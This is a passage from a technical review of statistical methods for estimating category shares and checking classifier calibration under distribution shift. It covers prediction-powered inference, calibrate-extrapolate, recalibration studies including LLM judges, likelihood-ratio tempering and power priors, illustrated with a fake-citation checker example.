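| Confusion-matrix inversion (stabilised) | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| EM | 14.1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Incremental prior updating | 12.6 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method from 2026. It first counts the predicted categories of the cases that the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each one's probabilities for the category shares counted so far, and adds its most likely category to the count. Finally, it corrects every case with the resulting shares and counts again. The method needs less exact calibration than EM because it counts only each case's most likely category.

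It beat EM in all the photograph tests in the table, but did slightly worse than EM on handwritten digits under a drastic shift when the scores were calibrated only by temperature scaling. It also needs a classifier that is confident and right about most cases. It could not return 3.5% for the conference, because all the flagged references have the same score, so the final count would include all 800 or none. Better estimates of the shares did not always improve decisions. Under drastic shifts, correcting the scores made the classifier slightly more accurate overall but considerably worse at finding members of the rare categories.

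### Prediction-powered inference

All these methods carry something over from old data. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a random sample of the new population for which people have established the true labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

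The analyst takes the model's average output on the unlabelled cases and corrects it by the model's average error on the labelled sample:

$$\hat\pi = \bar f_{\text{unlabelled}} + (\bar y_{\text{labelled}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is 1 for a fake and 0 otherwise. Suppose the conference has people check 200 randomly chosen references in addition to the 10,000, and they find seven fakes. The checker had flagged six of these fakes and ten genuine references. So 8% of the sample was flagged and 3.5% was fake, the average error is −4.5 points, and the estimate is 8% − 4.5%, or 3.5%. This method doesn't assume label shift or any particular sensitivity, and its estimate is right on average over random samples, however bad the classifier is.

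But the conference could also have ignored the checker and reported that seven of 200 references were fake. Chen and colleagues' formulas give these standard errors for the example:

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The 200 labels alone | 1.3 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | 1.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates measured on the same 200 | 1.9 |
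| Rogan-Gladen, error rates known exactly | 0.3 |

Plain prediction-powered inference is worse than using the labels without the checker. With labels alone, the estimate is uncertain because the number of fakes in the sample varies by chance, and 3.5% of references are fake. The plain method's uncertainty comes mainly from chance variation in the number of checker errors in the sample, and the checker is wrong about 5.2% of references. If the 200 references had by chance included 13 false alarms instead of ten, the average error would have been −6 points and the estimate would have dropped to 2.0%, although the sample still contained seven fakes.

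The tuned version multiplies the model's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\pi = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}}).$$

A weight of 0 gives the estimate from the labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the plain method. If the labelled sample has more flags than the rest of the population, it probably has more fakes too, so the estimate should come down by an amount that depends on the weight. Chen and colleagues show that with many unlabelled cases, the best weight is close to the share of fakes among flagged references minus the share among unflagged ones. For the conference, that is 39.7% minus 0.4%, or about 0.39. The tuned method therefore counts an extra flag as about 0.39 of a fake, whereas the plain method counts it as a whole one. With 13 false alarms, the tuned estimate would be 2.9% instead of 2.0%.

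The plain method beats the labels alone only if the best weight is above one half. If half the references were fake, the same checker would have a best weight of about 0.84, and the plain method would cut the standard error from 3.5 percentage points to 2.0. The plain method tends to fail for rare categories. When only 3.5% of references are fake, even the tuned weight helps only modestly, and the conference would get the same precision from about 300 labels without the checker. The weight also has to be estimated, and with seven fakes in the sample the estimate will be rough.

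The last two rows of the table show why the Rogan-Gladen correction remains attractive. However, Chen and colleagues prove that, for an imperfect classifier, it is less precise in large samples than even the plain method if both use the same random labels. They also tested this on people's choices between answers from pairs of chatbots, using language models to predict the choices and 10% of the choices as labels. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for the share of people who preferred one chatbot were almost uninformative, at 76 to 96 percentage points wide, while the tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The correction becomes very precise only when the error rates are already well known, and the result then depends on those rates still being right.

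Prediction-powered inference fails if the labelled sample is not random. Suppose half the conference's references are to old papers, 2% of them fake, and half are to new papers, 5% of them fake. Overall, 3.5% of the references are fake. If three quarters of the labelled references are to old papers, only about 2.75% of the labelled sample will be fake.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to such covariate shift. The analyst must specify whether the estimate is for the population the labels came from, the unlabelled one, or both together. To estimate the rate among the conference's unlabelled references, each label on a new paper would count double and each label on an old paper two thirds, so that the weighted labels match the mix of new and old papers in the unlabelled group. This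 works only if the chance that a reference of a given age is fake is the same in both groups. Zou and colleagues also extend the method beyond averages, to quantities such as a classifier's true and false positive rates. They prove that, without covariate shift, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone, given the right weight and a large sample.

### Calibrate, then extrapolate

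An organisation that wants a new estimate every month may not be able to pay for new labels each time. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, divide the task into two phases. In the calibration phase, people label a sample from one dataset, and the analyst works out how scores and true categories go together there. In the extrapolation phase, the analyst has only scores for a later dataset and must decide what has stayed the same. There are two main options:

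- The scores within each true category have the same distribution as before. This is label shift, and it leads to Rogan-Gladen and similar methods.
- Cases with a given score are true as often as before. This is a stable calibration curve, and the estimate is the average of the calibrated probabilities.

Suppose the checker flags 12% of references at the next conference, up from 8%. If we assume its error rates are stable, the share of fakes has risen from 3.5% to 8.2%. If we instead assume the calibration curve is stable, 39.7% of flagged and 0.4% of unflagged references are still fake, and the share is only 5.1%. The first assumption amplifies changes in the flag rate and can produce impossible values. The second dampens them and, for this checker, always gives an estimate between 0.4% and 39.7%. The data from the next conference fit both assumptions, so an error as large as the gap between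 the two estimates may remain after any of these corrections.

Wu and Resnick simulated datasets of 20,000 items in which one assumption or the other was true, with a strong and a weak classifier:

| What was really stable | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable scores within categories | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within categories | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
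| Scores within categories | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gives a good estimate under the right assumption, but under the wrong one it estimates 98% when the true share is 33%. A strong classifier reduces this error.

Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between label shift and a stable calibration curve by asking what causes what. In an outbreak, the disease causes the symptoms, so label shift is reasonable. A comment's words cause readers to find it toxic, so a stable calibration curve is more natural. By this reasoning, label shift suits fake references, since someone invents the reference before any checker sees it. But the direction of causation is not enough to decide, because a checker may give the same score to invented papers and to real ones too recent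 for its database. If recent papers become more common, a smaller share of references with that score will be fake, and the calibration curve will change.

To choose between the assumptions, the analyst can also run both methods with two independent classifiers and prefer the assumption under which their estimates agree. Labeling a small second sample from the later dataset is a more direct test, because it shows which property stayed the same.

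Wu and Resnick applied both assumptions to comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in every week of 2022. Their classifier was Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, and crowdworkers had labelled about 3,500 comments from August 2021. The estimates from the two assumptions differed by much more than the sampling error. Towards the end of the year, the choice of assumption determined whether Twitter/X or Reddit appeared more toxic. In May 2022 Perspective API changed and began to return lower scores. The estimates that assumed stable scores within categories fell at once, while those based on the calibration curve hardly moved. Because a sudden drop in actual toxicity that week is unlikely, Wu and Resnick count this in favour of the calibration curve.

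For a single estimate at one point in time, the advice is simpler. If the categories are roughly balanced, it is to label a random sample and report each category's share, because the classifier adds little. If one category is rare, it is to use the classifier's scores to decide which cases to label.

### Labels from flagged items only

People mostly check the cases a classifier flags. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, notes that medical researchers also usually confirm the diagnosis only for people who tested positive. When a past decision determines which cases have a known outcome, statisticians call this selective labelling. For example, lenders learn whether a borrower repays only if they approved the loan.

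Suppose the conference's staff check all 800 flagged references and find 318 fakes. They now know the checker's precision, 39.7%, and that at least 3.2% of all references are fake. They don't know how many fakes the checker missed, and the same result is compatible with very different totals:

| True sensitivity | Fakes missed | True share of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 3.5% |
| 50% | 318 | 6.4% |
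| 30% | 742 | 10.6% |

Checking the flags more carefully or collecting more of them does not help, and neither does reweighting. Ulichney and Coston assume that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. An analyst can give extra weight to a kind of case that people rarely check, but unflagged references had no chance of being checked, so there is nothing to weight. Prediction-powered inference on these labels would give an impossible base rate of −52%, because it would add the average error among flagged references, −60 points, to the flag rate of 8%.

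Checking some unflagged references too would fix this. If the staff checked 200 at random and found no fakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of unflagged references were fake, which would put the overall share of fakes between 3.2% and roughly 4.5%.

The staff can sample some references at higher rates than others, as long as they know each reference's chance of being selected and weight the results accordingly. With 200 labels split evenly between flagged and unflagged references, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 for a simple random sample and 1.1 for the tuned method. The checker is therefore more useful here for choosing which references to label than for correcting the result afterwards. But about two in three of these split samples would contain no missed fakes, so the staff should report an upper limit for missed fakes rather than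 assume there are none.

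## Testing calibration outside the training conditions

Labelled cases can also show whether a classifier's scores are calibrated. If they are not, an analyst can use the labels to learn a correction and apply it to later scores, which is called recalibration. The labels usually come from the old conditions, because developers already have those labels. Experiments since 2019 show that such a correction often stops working after a shift and sometimes does harm.

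### How recalibration works

The base-rate correction adds the same amount to the log odds of every score. Temperature scaling instead divides them all by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$\text{new odds} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/T}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the scores less confident. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19, and 0.50 stays the same. With several categories, the analyst raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes temperature scaling as the simplest of the methods it compares and often the most effective.

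To find $T$, the analyst minimises the log loss on labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. The log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true category. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that changing $T$ never changes which category comes first, so accuracy stays the same. They also warn about small samples. If the classifier makes no errors on the labelled cases, the best temperature is zero, and every score becomes 0 or 1. A classifier with 95% accuracy has a 44% chance of making no errors on 16 cases. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

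Temperature scaling can't repair scores that are too high throughout. The ten invented citation scores from the first section average 0.48, although only three of the ten references are fake. The best temperature for these scores is about 0.96, which barely changes them. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, so it would lower the average to 0.30.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula, only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the cases by score, and wherever neighbouring groups are in the wrong order, it merges them and gives both their average. For the ten citations, the six lowest scores become 0 and the two highest become 1. The fake reference with a score of 0.60 and the genuine one with 0.85 are in the wrong order, so both get 0.5. Ten cases are too few to justify probabilities of 0 and 1, and the method needs far more data than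 temperature scaling.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments without a deliberate shift. It ranked the methods by Brier score, because binning can reduce the ECE while making the predictions worse overall. Smooth corrections beat those that sort scores into bins. In the largest group of tests, which used tabular data to make yes/no predictions, no method consistently improved on the original scores.

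### Why an old correction can't anticipate a shift

A recalibration map always gives the same output for the same score. If 80% of the cases with a score of 0.9 were true in the data used to fit it, the map turns 0.9 into 0.8. It still returns 0.8 in a new population where only 60% of such cases are true.

The map therefore removes the error that the model had before the shift and leaves the error that the shift adds. In the invented example below, the shift adds 15 percentage points to the gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Confidence means the score of the model's top choice.

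| Model before the shift | Old gap | New gap, original scores | New gap, recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | +10 | +25 | +15 |
| Well calibrated | 0 | +15 | +15 |
| Underconfident | −10 | +5 | +15 |

Recalibration helps the overconfident model, does nothing for the well-calibrated one and harms the underconfident one. In practice, calibration gaps don't simply add, because temperature scaling works on log odds, but the published experiments include all three outcomes.

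### Experiments with image classifiers

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of calibration under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using classifiers for images, text and online advertising. The main image tests used 80 distortions (16 types at five strengths each). With temperature scaling, the ECE was low under mild distortion but rose significantly as the distortion grew. Recalibrated networks still did better than unrecalibrated ones, as expected from the table, because networks of that time were overconfident. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the gain.

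Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that a classifier meets in use. At Imperial College London, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore used eight tasks with real shifts:

| Task | What differed in the new images |
|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | Other members of each category, such as polar bears instead of sloth bears |
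| Everyday categories (Entity30) | Other members of each category |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | Places and mix of species |
| Objects (DomainNet) | Drawings, paintings and clip art instead of photographs |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon) | Hospitals and their staining |
| Chest X-rays | Scanners, patients and prevalence |
| Retina photographs | Countries, equipment and prevalence |
| Mammograms | Scanners |

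Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models. Some started from random weights, in six network designs, and others from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of images. The five training methods they compared were standard training, focal loss, label smoothing (which sets the target for the right answer slightly below 100%), entropy regularisation (which penalises confident outputs), and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. They then applied temperature scaling, isotonic regression, a hybrid of the two, and an energy-based method designed for shifts.

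Without recalibration, the combined training method had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks among models trained from scratch. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of standard training. After recalibration, no training method had a consistent advantage.

For single models, the addition to recalibration that helped most was Roschewitz and colleagues' use of texture photographs unrelated to the task, each labelled as equally likely to belong to every category. They added about one for every ten real calibration images. With models trained from scratch, this gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as the energy-based method. With foundation models, it gave the best average over old and new conditions on six of the eight tasks.

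The textures contain no information about new scanners or hospitals. They affect temperature scaling because a case labelled this way can only push the fitted temperature up, which makes every score less confident. This is a sensible hedge if confidence usually falls too little after a shift, but it makes the scores too cautious when nothing has changed. On five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on the old kind of images.

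Roschewitz and colleagues found that models that started from foundation models were better calibrated in both old and new conditions, whatever the correction. Based on an additional test, they attributed this to the models' earlier training rather than their size. Ensembles of three models also improved calibration in both conditions. Temperature scaling worked better under shift when applied to each model before averaging, but applying it after averaging was often better for the old conditions. Adding textures often made the ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already reduced their confidence. Ensembles of recalibrated foundation models gave the best results overall.

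Recalibrating models on old data can also help when combining them, even if their scores remain miscalibrated on new data. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022), each ensemble averaged the recalibrated predictions of a standard model and one trained to withstand shifts. Across 11 natural shifts, average accuracy on new data was 65.2% for the standard models, 72.3% for the robust models and 74.5% for the ensembles. The individual models were usually still badly miscalibrated on the new data, but recalibration made one overconfident model less likely to dominate the average.

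### When recalibration does harm or nothing

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, studied six image networks and found that the three newest, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary test images. Temperature scaling corrected this well, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But distorting the images made the networks more confident relative to their accuracy, which offset their original underconfidence and lowered the ECE of the uncorrected scores. Recalibration had already removed that underconfidence, so it could no longer offset the effect of distortion. At the two strongest levels of distortion, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it, and the other recalibration methods also made calibration worse. Recalibration also left ConvNeXt worse calibrated on a set of real photographs chosen because an older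 network had misclassified them.

Recalibration still helped two older networks, ResNet and ViT, on the same photographs. The pattern also depends on the data, because when Hekler and colleagues adapted networks to pictures of skin lesions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with distortion even for the newer designs. An analyst therefore can't infer the direction of the error from a model's age.

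In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted on clear images made almost no difference to calibration on cloudy ones. They tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and trained only a simple final layer on top. On four satellite and aerial datasets, the specialised encoders, which were pretrained on such images, had an average ECE of 0.034, so there was little to correct. They fitted the temperature on 400 clear images per dataset and then added artificial clouds. At the third of five cloud levels, mean accuracy across all the encoders had fallen from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling changed the average ECE at that level from 0.400 to 0.403 for specialised encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose ones.

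Ensembles helped somewhat at the third level, but at the fifth they made one encoder, Prithvi, worse. A final layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

Lehmann's and Roschewitz's results on foundation models seem to conflict, since specialised pretraining made calibration under cloud worse, but they come from different comparisons. Roschewitz and colleagues compared foundation models with models trained from scratch and fine-tuned them for each task, while Lehmann and colleagues compared two kinds of pretrained encoder and left both frozen. Foundation models may be a good starting point, but their calibration still needs to be tested in the new conditions.

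### Language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, examined language models used as judges, which give a probability that another model's answer is correct. They fitted corrections to these probabilities on one type of task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarisation. They tested 1,176 of these transfers across 13 judges and eight types of task. The table covers the main 448, which used eight small open models as judges. A negative change in the Brier score means the correction improved on the original scores.

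| Correction | Labels used | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | Old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | Old task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling, then EM for the new base rate | Old task | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

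Temperature scaling transferred much better here than in the satellite experiment, but the original scores were very poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Temperature scaling fitted on the old task lowered the average to 0.267, still slightly worse than always answering 50%. Much of the improvement probably came just from making the judges less confident.

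Platt scaling on labels from the old task was less helpful and more harmful for better judges. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it raised the Brier score by 0.018 on average and made 55% of transfers worse. Platt scaling on 16 labels from the new task lowered the score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one large commercial judge, had the best original Brier scores, at 0.232. Old-task Platt scaling worsened them by 0.052, and new-task Platt scaling improved them by the same amount.

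These results are averages over tests of only 24 items for each judge and new task. The 95% interval for the share of transfers made worse by temperature scaling was 0% to 24% with new labels and 2% to 26% with old ones, so the difference could easily be chance. The advantage of new labels is clearer for Platt scaling, which estimates a constant as well as a slope. The constant depends heavily on how often the answers are right, which differs between tasks.

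### What unlabelled cases can and cannot reveal

New inputs are often available long before anyone has labelled them, so one way to test for a shift is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it succeeds, the inputs have changed. Afrin and Shihab did this with the text of the questions, and in the typical transfer the classifier separated the two tasks perfectly. But some of these transfers went well and others badly, so the test did not identify the harmful ones. Reweighting the old cases to resemble the new ones did not help either, because no old questions were similar enough to the new ones to receive extra weight.

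An analyst can also check whether the average score or the share of cases flagged has changed, though stable scores are only weak evidence that the classifier is still reliable. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiment with clear images, setting aside the 10% with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to nothing as the images became severely corrupted, and many of the wrong answers had high confidence.

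The network's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers from which the final layer makes its prediction, gives some information about calibration under corruption, but a small change in it doesn't necessarily mean the network remains well calibrated. Across 15 combinations of corruption type and strength, the encoders whose representations changed least tended to show the largest rise in ECE, although the correlation was statistically significant in only six. One explanation is that the final layer stays confident because its input has barely changed.

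Disagreement between two classifiers gives a firmer result, because on a yes/no question exactly one of them must be wrong. If two citation checkers disagree on 20% of new references, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one checker is wrong on 10% or more. Agreement proves much less, because both may make the same mistake.

None of these tests can detect a pure concept shift. Suppose a checker gives 100 references a score of 0.25 and another 100 a score of 0.75. The conference then changes what counts as fake:

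| Score | References | Fake, old rule | Fake, stricter rule | Fake, relationship reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 25 | 40 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 75 | 90 | 25 |

Every column has the same references, scores, flags and any disagreements with another checker. Yet the average calibration error is 0 under the old rule, 15 points under the stricter rule and 50 points in the last column. Afrin and Shihab use the reversed case in a proof. Half the references are fake both before and after the reversal, so even knowing the new base rate would not expose the problem.

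They also prove that no use of unlabelled data can guarantee a repair. For example, if all the new cases look identical and the true probability is either 25% or 75%, any method receives the same data in both situations and must return the same number. The safest answer is 50%, which is wrong by 25 points either way.

### What 100 or 300 fresh labels can establish

Suppose a classifier's top choices have an average score of 80% in the new population, and people check a random sample of them. The table gives the 95% confidence interval if 80% of the sample is right. The last column gives the drop in true accuracy from 80% that the check would detect about four times in five.

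| Fresh labels | 95% interval | Detectable drop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 12 points |
| 300 | 75% to 84% | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 4 points |

If 74 of 100 choices are right, the 95% interval is 65% to 82%, and the claimed 80% could still be correct. If 222 of 300 are right, also 74%, the interval is 69% to 79%, and the classifier is overconfident. A hundred labels are enough to detect a severe loss of calibration like the one under cloud, but not a moderate one.

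This check tests only the average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the reversed citation example, the average score matches the share of fakes exactly. A reliability table would expose the reversal, but it divides the labels into small groups. With 100 labels in five equal groups, a group with 16 of 20 cases right has an interval of 58% to 92%. With 300 labels, a group with 48 of 60 right has an interval of 68% to 88%.

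Chance also inflates the ECE in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gave scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in equal numbers, its measured ECE would average about 0.08 with 100 labels and 0.04 with 300. A measured ECE of 0.08 on 100 labels is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. Neither sample is large enough to reliably detect a change as small as the 0.018 that Hekler and colleagues found for EVA.

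A test that estimates fewer quantities makes better use of the labels. Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. The analyst estimates $1/T$ on the new cases and checks whether it differs from 1. A value below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a value above 1 means they vary too little. For yes/no scores spread like the ten citation scores, an estimate of 1 would have a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.4 with 100 labels and 0.8 to 1.2 with 300. If the log odds were twice as large as they should be, the true value would be 0.5, and a test with 100 labels would nearly always detect the error. Adding a constant, as in Platt scaling, also lets the test detect scores that are too high or too low throughout.

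Stronger guarantees need many more labels. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that can prove, with few assumptions about the data, that a transferred correction has failed. The test needs at least 1,266 labels per task to keep its margin for each estimated average within five points. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it caught only 13% of the corrections that were off by more than ten points on average. They conclude that a small set of labels is better used to fit a new temperature. That is reasonable when the scores are as poor as their judges' scores, but 16 labels can't show that the new scores are calibrated.

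For a rare category, it again helps to sample some cases at higher rates than others. The analyst should draw a similar number of cases at random from each range of scores, then compare the average score in each range with the share of fakes there. The check applies only to the version of the classifier that produced the scores, and a hosted model can change while keeping the same name, as Claude Opus 4.7 did.

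## Reducing the weight of a model outside its training conditions

If a calibration test goes badly, or nobody has labelled new cases, an analyst can still use a classifier's score but give it less weight. For a single case, this means moving the likelihood ratio closer to 1. For a population estimate, such as the share of fake references at a conference, the analyst can count the model's prediction as fewer observations or correct it by the size of its past errors.

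### Tempering the likelihood ratio

Tempering multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio $L$ by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which is the same as raising $L$ to the power $w$:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L^{w}.$$

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews down-weighting the evidence as a general remedy for Bayesian calculations that rely on a wrong model. A weight below 1 reduces the evidence's influence relative to the prior.

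The third column below shows the results for a citation checker's score with a likelihood ratio of 19 at a base rate of 2%. The last column shows the tempting mistake of applying the weight to the final probability of 28% instead of to the evidence.

| Weight | Likelihood ratio after tempering | Probability of a fake | Result of tempering the 28% itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 9.1 | 16% | 33% |
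| 0.5 | 4.4 | 8% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 4% | 44% |
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 50% |

In the last column, the probability that the reference is fake wrongly increases as the analyst trusts the checker less. Without the checker, the analyst would still know that 2% of references are fake, so the probability should fall back to 2%. After a low score with a likelihood ratio of 1/19, the probability rises as the checker is given less weight, from 0.1% at full weight to 0.5% at half weight and 2% at zero weight.

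Tempering the raw score before correcting for the base rate gives the right answer only if the classes were balanced in the source data. Otherwise, the analyst has to divide out the source data's base rate before tempering.

Forensic scientists similarly shrink likelihood ratios towards 1. Morrison and Poh, in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, test ways of doing this in comparisons of voices, faces and glass fragments. One method caps the ratio at the point where a single additional misleading result would make the system worse than one that always reports 1. Another adds a few artificial data points that favour neither hypothesis. A simpler practice is to report the cautious end of an interval, for example "at least 100" when the 90% interval runs from 100 to 10,000.

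These methods guard against small samples, so they shrink less as the sample grows. A large sample from the wrong conditions gets almost no shrinkage, so the methods don't protect against distribution shift. Morrison and Poh warn that the ratios will be miscalibrated if the training recordings differ substantially from those in the case, for example in background noise or telephone quality.

### Choosing the weight

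An analyst who has labels from the new population can choose the weight that minimizes log loss on them. This is temperature scaling applied to the likelihood ratio, with the base rate handled separately. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) also describes choosing the weight by held-out performance as straightforward. Checks that need no held-out data are less dependable. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a proposal to choose the weight by comparing the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model, and proves that this check can't be used to distinguish between weights in simple Gaussian models.

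Without new labels, past failures give a rough idea of the weight. When GPT-5.1 checked newer papers, the likelihood ratio of its flags fell from 2.0 to about 1.3, a weight of about 0.4. If genuine references get a particular score three times as often as they used to, a likelihood ratio of 19 falls to 6.3, a weight of about 0.6. Half weight is therefore defensible for a moderate shift, but only as a guess. A weight between 0 and 1 can't correct a score that was too cautious or one whose meaning has reversed.

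The exact weight often doesn't affect the decision. At the 3.2% threshold from the syphilis example, the analyst should act whether the probability is 28% or 8%. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and neither probability is high enough. The weight would matter if the threshold fell between the two, at 15% for example.

### Power priors

Power priors apply the same idea to a whole dataset. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) explains them for clinical trials that borrow data from earlier trials. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1, so that $n_0$ old observations count as roughly $a_0 n_0$ new ones.

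Suppose people labelled 1,000 of last year's references and found 35 fakes, and a model based on these data predicts that 3.5% of this year's references are fake. This year they label 200 references and find 14 fakes, or 7%. If the old data have full weight, the combined estimate is 49 fakes in 1,200 references, or 4.1%. With $a_0 = 0.1$, the old data count as 3.5 fakes in 100, and the estimate is 17.5 in 300, or 5.8%.

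Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the best power for predicting the new data:

$$a_0^* = \frac{d}{2 n_0 D + d}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of quantities being estimated, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the old and new distributions differ per observation. If the true share has risen from 3.5% to 7%, $D$ is 0.011, and the 1,000 old labels are worth 42 new ones. Even a million old labels would be worth no more than 44, because $d/(2D)$ is an upper limit. If the share has risen only to 5%, the 1,000 old labels are worth about 160.

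To choose the power, the analyst has to know how far the population has moved, which is uncertain. Reznik shows that a rough guess is enough, since a power twice as large as the best one does little harm. Full weight can do great harm, and using a large incompatible dataset at full weight is far worse than using no old data.

### Mixtures that respond to conflict

A fixed power gives the old data the same weight whether or not the new labels agree with them. A robust mixture prior adjusts the weight instead. It combines two priors, one based on the model and one deliberately vague, each with a starting probability. New data then change the odds on the model-based part by Bayes' rule:

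$$\text{updated odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \frac{P(\text{new data} \mid \text{model-based prior})}{P(\text{new data} \mid \text{vague prior})}.$$

For the conference, suppose the model-based prior counts as much as having seen 35 fakes in 1,000 references, and the vague prior treats every share of fakes from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each prior starts with a weight of 50%. The table shows the estimated share of fakes for different numbers of fakes among this year's 200 labeled references.

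| Fakes found | Labels alone | Model at full weight | Model at one-tenth weight | Mixture | Final weight of the model in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 97% |
| 14 | 7.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 66% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 2% |

Twenty fakes are so improbable under the model-based prior that the mixture gives that prior almost no weight, while the fixed power prior still pulls the estimate down to 7.8%. *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding* (2026) recommends mixtures for this reason. In its simulations, a mixture did about as well as a fixed power prior when the two sources agreed, and only the mixture had a guaranteed limit on the damage when they disagreed.

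The middle row shows a weakness, because the model keeps two thirds of the weight even though fourteen fakes are twice what it predicted. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, found the same problem in a hypothetical drug trial, where moderate conflict left enough borrowing to bias the results.

They also show that when the vague part has an enormous variance, the informative part keeps all the weight, however badly it conflicts with the data. A prior that spreads its probability over a huge range makes any particular result extremely improbable, so even a bad prediction looks better by comparison, an effect known as Lindley's paradox. Ratta and colleagues solve this by choosing the variance and the starting weight together, with a lower starting weight on the model when the vague part is wider.

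### AI predictions as a prior

Ročková and O'Hagan (2025), in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, turn the output of an AI model into a prior. The model labels cases that no person has labelled, and the analyst adds them to the $n$ real labels with a total weight of $\alpha$, which works like a number of extra observations. For a simple share, the estimate is on average

$$\frac{n \times \text{share among real labels} + \alpha \times \text{share among AI labels}}{n+\alpha}.$$

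For more complicated quantities, the method fits a model many times, giving the real and AI-labelled cases different random weights each time, and uses the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty.

One test was to diagnose six similar skin diseases from symptoms, with 58 labelled patients. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied probabilities for other patients, though its diagnoses were only about 60% accurate. The best total weight for these AI labels was $\alpha = 1$, which made a neural network's predictions 5% more accurate than with the real labels alone. When $\alpha$ was above about 10, the AI labels made the predictions worse.

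In a second test, a computer vision model labelled about 15,000 galaxy images as spiral or not, and people labelled 1,000. The AI labels could together count as at most about 500 human labels while the 90% intervals still contained the true share of spirals about 90% of the time. At that weight, the interval was about as wide as with prediction-powered inference.

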